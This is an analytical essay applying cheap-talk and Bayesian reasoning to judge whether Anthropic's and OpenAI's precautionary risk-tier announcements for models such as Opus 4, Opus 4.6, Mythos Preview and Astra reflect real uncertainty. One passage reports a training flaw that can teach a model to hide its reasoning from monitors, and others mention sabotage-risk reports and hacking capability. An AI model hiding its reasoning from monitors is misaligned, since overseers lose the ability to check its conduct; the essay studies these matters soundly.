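A developer "ties its hands" when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a published threshold. It bears sunk costs when it pays at the outset, for example to build isolated test environments. Installment costs are paid later, like the computing power that OpenAI spends on monitoring Astra. Reducible costs are also paid at the outset, but the developer can earn them back. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking functions may be partly reducible, because the company also sells such functions to vetted defenders, so a restriction that loses some customers can help win others. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI is counting on income from defensive cybersecurity and wants its new head of revenue to concentrate on those sales.

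By itself, a statement such as "we cannot rule it out" is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed sender's interests differ from the listener's, the sender in equilibrium reports only a range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and wants the public to act as though it were 0.1 higher. The public can't trust a precise figure, because the developer would inflate it. The most informative messages it can trust are "low", for anything below 0.3, and "high", for anything above. The public then acts as though the danger were 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at 0.3 would like the public to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains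 nothing by choosing the wrong message. If the developer wanted to add 0.25 or more, nothing it said would be informative.

The "high" message in this example covers seven-tenths of the scale, much as "cannot rule out" covers everything from a few per cent to near certainty. We should therefore expect a vague verdict both from a developer whose interests differ moderately from the public's and from one that honestly doesn't know.

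How much a sender can convey through talk depends on how far its interests diverge from the listener's. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a sender can reveal everything if it wants exactly what the listener wants, and nothing if their interests are directly opposed. Developers fall between these cases because they share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also have products to sell.

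*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If outsiders can check a developer's evidence, they can therefore treat a conspicuous gap in it as bad news. Most tier claims fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, since a developer can distort the truth slightly but risks a fine or a leak if it lies outright.

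### How far an observation should move the odds

An observation helps only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance if candid ÷ chance if strategic)

In this example, a candid developer reports what it believes, and a strategic one makes whichever claim helps it. Suppose a developer has a new model that is much better at hacking, and a reader initially gives each type a 50% chance. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the last three rows start from the odds after the announcement.

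| Observation | Chance if candid | Chance if strategic | Ratio | Reader's new probability of "candid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer announces that it cannot rule out a higher tier | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| It then accepts a delay that costs more than the attention is worth | 40% | 10% | 4 | 83% |
| It later publishes a downgrade | 20% | 4% | 5 | 86% |
| It never publishes a downgrade | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 50% |

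The announcement barely changes the reader's view because a strategic developer would probably make it too. The delay and the downgrade are much more informative, although even a candid developer often wouldn't do either. If both happened and were independent, the probability would rise to 96%. They might not be independent, since a company with an unfinished product could have other reasons to delay and later change its mind.

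A missing downgrade only returns the reader to 50%. Candid developers seldom publish one either, so its absence is weak evidence of bad faith.

This evidence concerns what the developer believes. A candid developer can still be wrong about its model, and can still choose the timing and headline of its announcement to serve its own interests.

### What to look for, and how a developer could imitate it

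A developer that fixes and dates a threshold before seeing any results has less room to fit the verdict to its interests. A strategic developer could regain that room by using words such as "many" or "meaningful" and interpreting them later, or by rewording the threshold when a model comes close. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically falls short. On this view, the written rules are a serious guide to what developers care about, but developers won't always follow them literally. Mowshowitz would let developers loosen a rule on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar when a release is pending.

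A developer's costs help separate real uncertainty from signalling if they exceed the commercial benefit and the developer would otherwise have avoided them. A company can most easily fake such a cost by presenting a delay it needed anyway, because of unfinished work or a chip shortage, as a sacrifice for safety. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. To check such a claim, outsiders would need to know how long the delay lasted, what the company expected to sell in that time, and what its schedule had been before the warning.

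Internal safeguards adopted before the announcement are good evidence that a developer's concern is real, because few outsiders see them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. Few customers would choose a product because of this limit. However, a strategic developer could still relabel ordinary security work as a response to a dangerous model. OpenAI was already tightening security on its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in when it announced its concerns about Astra, so outsiders can't attribute all of its new controls to Astra.

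It also helps to look for results that count against the developer's claim. These are the tests the model failed if the developer claims it is dangerous, or the tests it passed and the mistakes the company made if the developer claims the risk is low. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated its risks low but disclosed several embarrassing errors. In one, the process that rewards a model during training unintentionally had access to Mythos Preview's written reasoning in 5.1% of episodes, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Mowshowitz praised these disclosures on the assumption that the company wasn't omitting the worst errors.

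A strategic developer would imitate candour by admitting small faults and hiding large ones. It could also publish an awkward result where few people will read it. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* notes that Anthropic typically opens its system cards with the capability assessment, while OpenAI puts it at the end.

Other reporting choices can't distinguish a candid developer from a strategic one. On its announcement page for Astra, OpenAI reported the highest score at any effort setting for each benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that rerunning evaluations under different conditions is "better for their marketing". They were discussing ordinary benchmarks. The highest score is also the right one for judging how dangerous a model could be, so both kinds of developer would report it.

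A developer that can't yet decide on a risk tier could name the test that would settle the question and a date for the result. It would then risk being publicly wrong. A strategic developer could run the test in private first and announce it as decisive only if it liked the result. Giving the plan to an outside body before anyone runs the test would prevent this.

A developer's willingness to lower a model's risk tier is ambiguous evidence of real uncertainty. Lowering the tier means admitting that the earlier warning was too strong, which a strategic developer would rather avoid. But it also lets the developer drop expensive safeguards, and by then the publicity from the warning is over. A developer could also downgrade an old model that hardly anyone uses. A downgrade is most persuasive if the model is still widely used and the developer publishes the new evidence with the decision.

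Giving outsiders access to the raw evidence makes a developer's risk-tier claim easier to verify. A developer could still imitate openness by inviting friendly testers, giving them only three days, or keeping the right to approve what they publish. Access is more convincing when testers choose their own tests and can announce that they have started.

A developer should need equally good evidence to state that a model has reached a threshold and to state that it hasn't. It can reasonably apply safeguards on weaker evidence, but that doesn't justify lowering the standard for whichever claim is convenient.

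Anthropic used different standards in its two best-known verdicts. Under its spring 2025 policy, it had to find a model "sufficiently below" a threshold before clearing it, so Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was too close to the mark of 2.8. Nine months later, the company placed Opus 4.6 below a different threshold after 15 employees had put the chance of a dangerous capability somewhere under 50%. A developer could also apply its announced standard unevenly by questioning only the answers it doesn't like. Anthropic did this, perhaps innocently, when it followed up only with employees who had given the more worrying answers.

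### Claims since May 2025

The table lists the main occasions on which Anthropic and OpenAI applied a tier as a precaution or announced that a model might reach one. It also includes two cases that don't quite fit, because Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below its threshold and had no threshold for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In one entry, a post quoted by HackerNoob.tips (2026), Altman said OpenAI would reach the High level in cybersecurity "soon".

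| Date | Claim | Stated uncertainty | Cost borne | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Had not determined that the model needed it | New filters and security controls | Still open |
| June 18, 2025 | OpenAI expects upcoming models to be High in biology | Relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" | Extra testing and early safeguards | Still open; precautionary rating 29 days later |
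| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | No "definitive evidence" | Full set of High safeguards | Still open |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5 as High in biology | Same precautionary wording | Probably small, since the safeguards existed | Still open |
| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI prepares as though any new model might be High in cybersecurity | Covered models that did not exist yet | Early work on safeguards | Still open; precautionary rating 57 days later |
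| January 23, 2026 | Altman expects High in cybersecurity "soon" | No exact date | None stated | Still open; precautionary rating 13 days later |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Could neither confirm it nor rule it out | Cybersecurity safeguards | Still open for this model |
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic places Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold but reports on sabotage risk anyway | Ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" | Preparing the report | Verdict stands |
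| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | Details of unpatched flaws withheld | About nine weeks of general sales | Large advance confirmed; no tier to confirm |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Called the assessment preliminary | Paused work, monitoring and some delay | Confirmed in 25 days |
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold | Conditional wording | None stated | Still open |

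OpenAI confirmed one of these tier claims, for Astra, and neither company has reversed any. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly lowered the tier of a model it had already rated. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Astra's tier, but that was a first rating of a different model. In the clearest revision, Anthropic raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August.

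The companies have left nearly all of the claims unresolved, so the lack of reversals doesn't mean that the claims were accurate. If the companies had resolved the four precautionary ratings of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and each independently had an even chance of being reversed, the chance of no reversals would have been one in 16.

OpenAI's advance warnings have been good forecasts of its own ratings, which followed within 29, 57, 13 and 25 days. But a company that controls both the warning and the rating can easily make them agree. Even the confirmation of Astra is, alone, weak evidence of OpenAI's candour, because a strategic developer would also have confirmed its own warning. The tests that OpenAI and outsiders published are much better evidence.

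### Judging the four cases

| What to look for | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed before the results | Yes, but Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before release | Yes, but the model scored above the 0.6 rule-out line | No threshold for hacking | Yes, in April 2025 |
| Cost greater than commercial benefit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
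| Internal safeguards before the announcement | Yes | Not central to the claim | Limited access from the start | Mostly from the same day |
| Contrary results published | Yes | In part | Yes, some of them weeks later | Yes, two days after the verdict |
| Settling test and date | Neither | Neither | Hashes allow some later checks | Neither |
| Willingness to lower the tier | Stated but not used | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not stated |
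| Outside access | Testers before release | METR, after release | Outside testers, but many flaws stayed secret | Testers before release, but product names stayed secret |
| Same standard of proof | Stricter for ruling out | Looser than for Opus 4 | No stated standard | No stated standard |

Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 looks real. The company published an uplift figure that fell within its own acceptable range and wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections. A developer that wanted to exaggerate the danger would have had little reason to do either. The cautious wording may also have helped Anthropic avoid commitments that applied once a model "reached" ASL-3, but that would be a motive for understating the danger, so it doesn't support the theory that Anthropic exaggerated it for marketing.

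More than 18 months later, Anthropic has not said whether Opus 4 met the threshold, which suggests that the company had little need for the answer once the safeguards were running. There is too little evidence to judge whether Anthropic timed or worded the announcement for effect.

With Opus 4.6, the suspicion is the opposite, because Anthropic had reasons to keep the model below the threshold. The best evidence of good faith is that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It made that commitment before it had Opus 4.6's results, and so gave up much of what it could have saved by placing the model below the threshold. It also published the score of 0.613 that prevented it from clearing the model automatically.

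Anthropic's handling of the employee survey is evidence that it applied a lower standard to a verdict that suited it. Anthropic probably believed that Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold, and METR's review suggests that it was right about the risk, though for reasons other than the survey.

The claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking was true, though the early publicity made many of the flaws it found sound more serious than they were. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, and it is stronger evidence if the lost sales were worth more than the attention. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they were, so the delay can't settle whether the warning was marketing.

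The hashes that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws commit the company to the details but don't show its motive. A sincere warning would have helped its share sale and security business as much as an exaggerated one.

OpenAI's claim about Astra has the best support of the four. The threshold was 16 months old, several outside groups tested the model before release, and later tests by the UK institute strengthened the verdict. OpenAI also published results that a critic could use against the claim, though it left them out of the announcement. For example, Irregular did not see Astra defeat a fully hardened target.

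OpenAI probably believed the August warning too. It was still holding back many Astra workloads on August 18, and a company only seeking attention would have had little reason to disrupt its own research for so long. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview four months earlier, but not its development.

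The record doesn't show how much of what OpenAI published was for effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company needed to look careful, and it was seeking customers for defensive cybersecurity. The warning could be true and sincere despite both motives. OpenAI could help readers weigh these motives by publishing how many days the Astra verdict added to the release schedule and how much the company has earned from selling the model to defenders.
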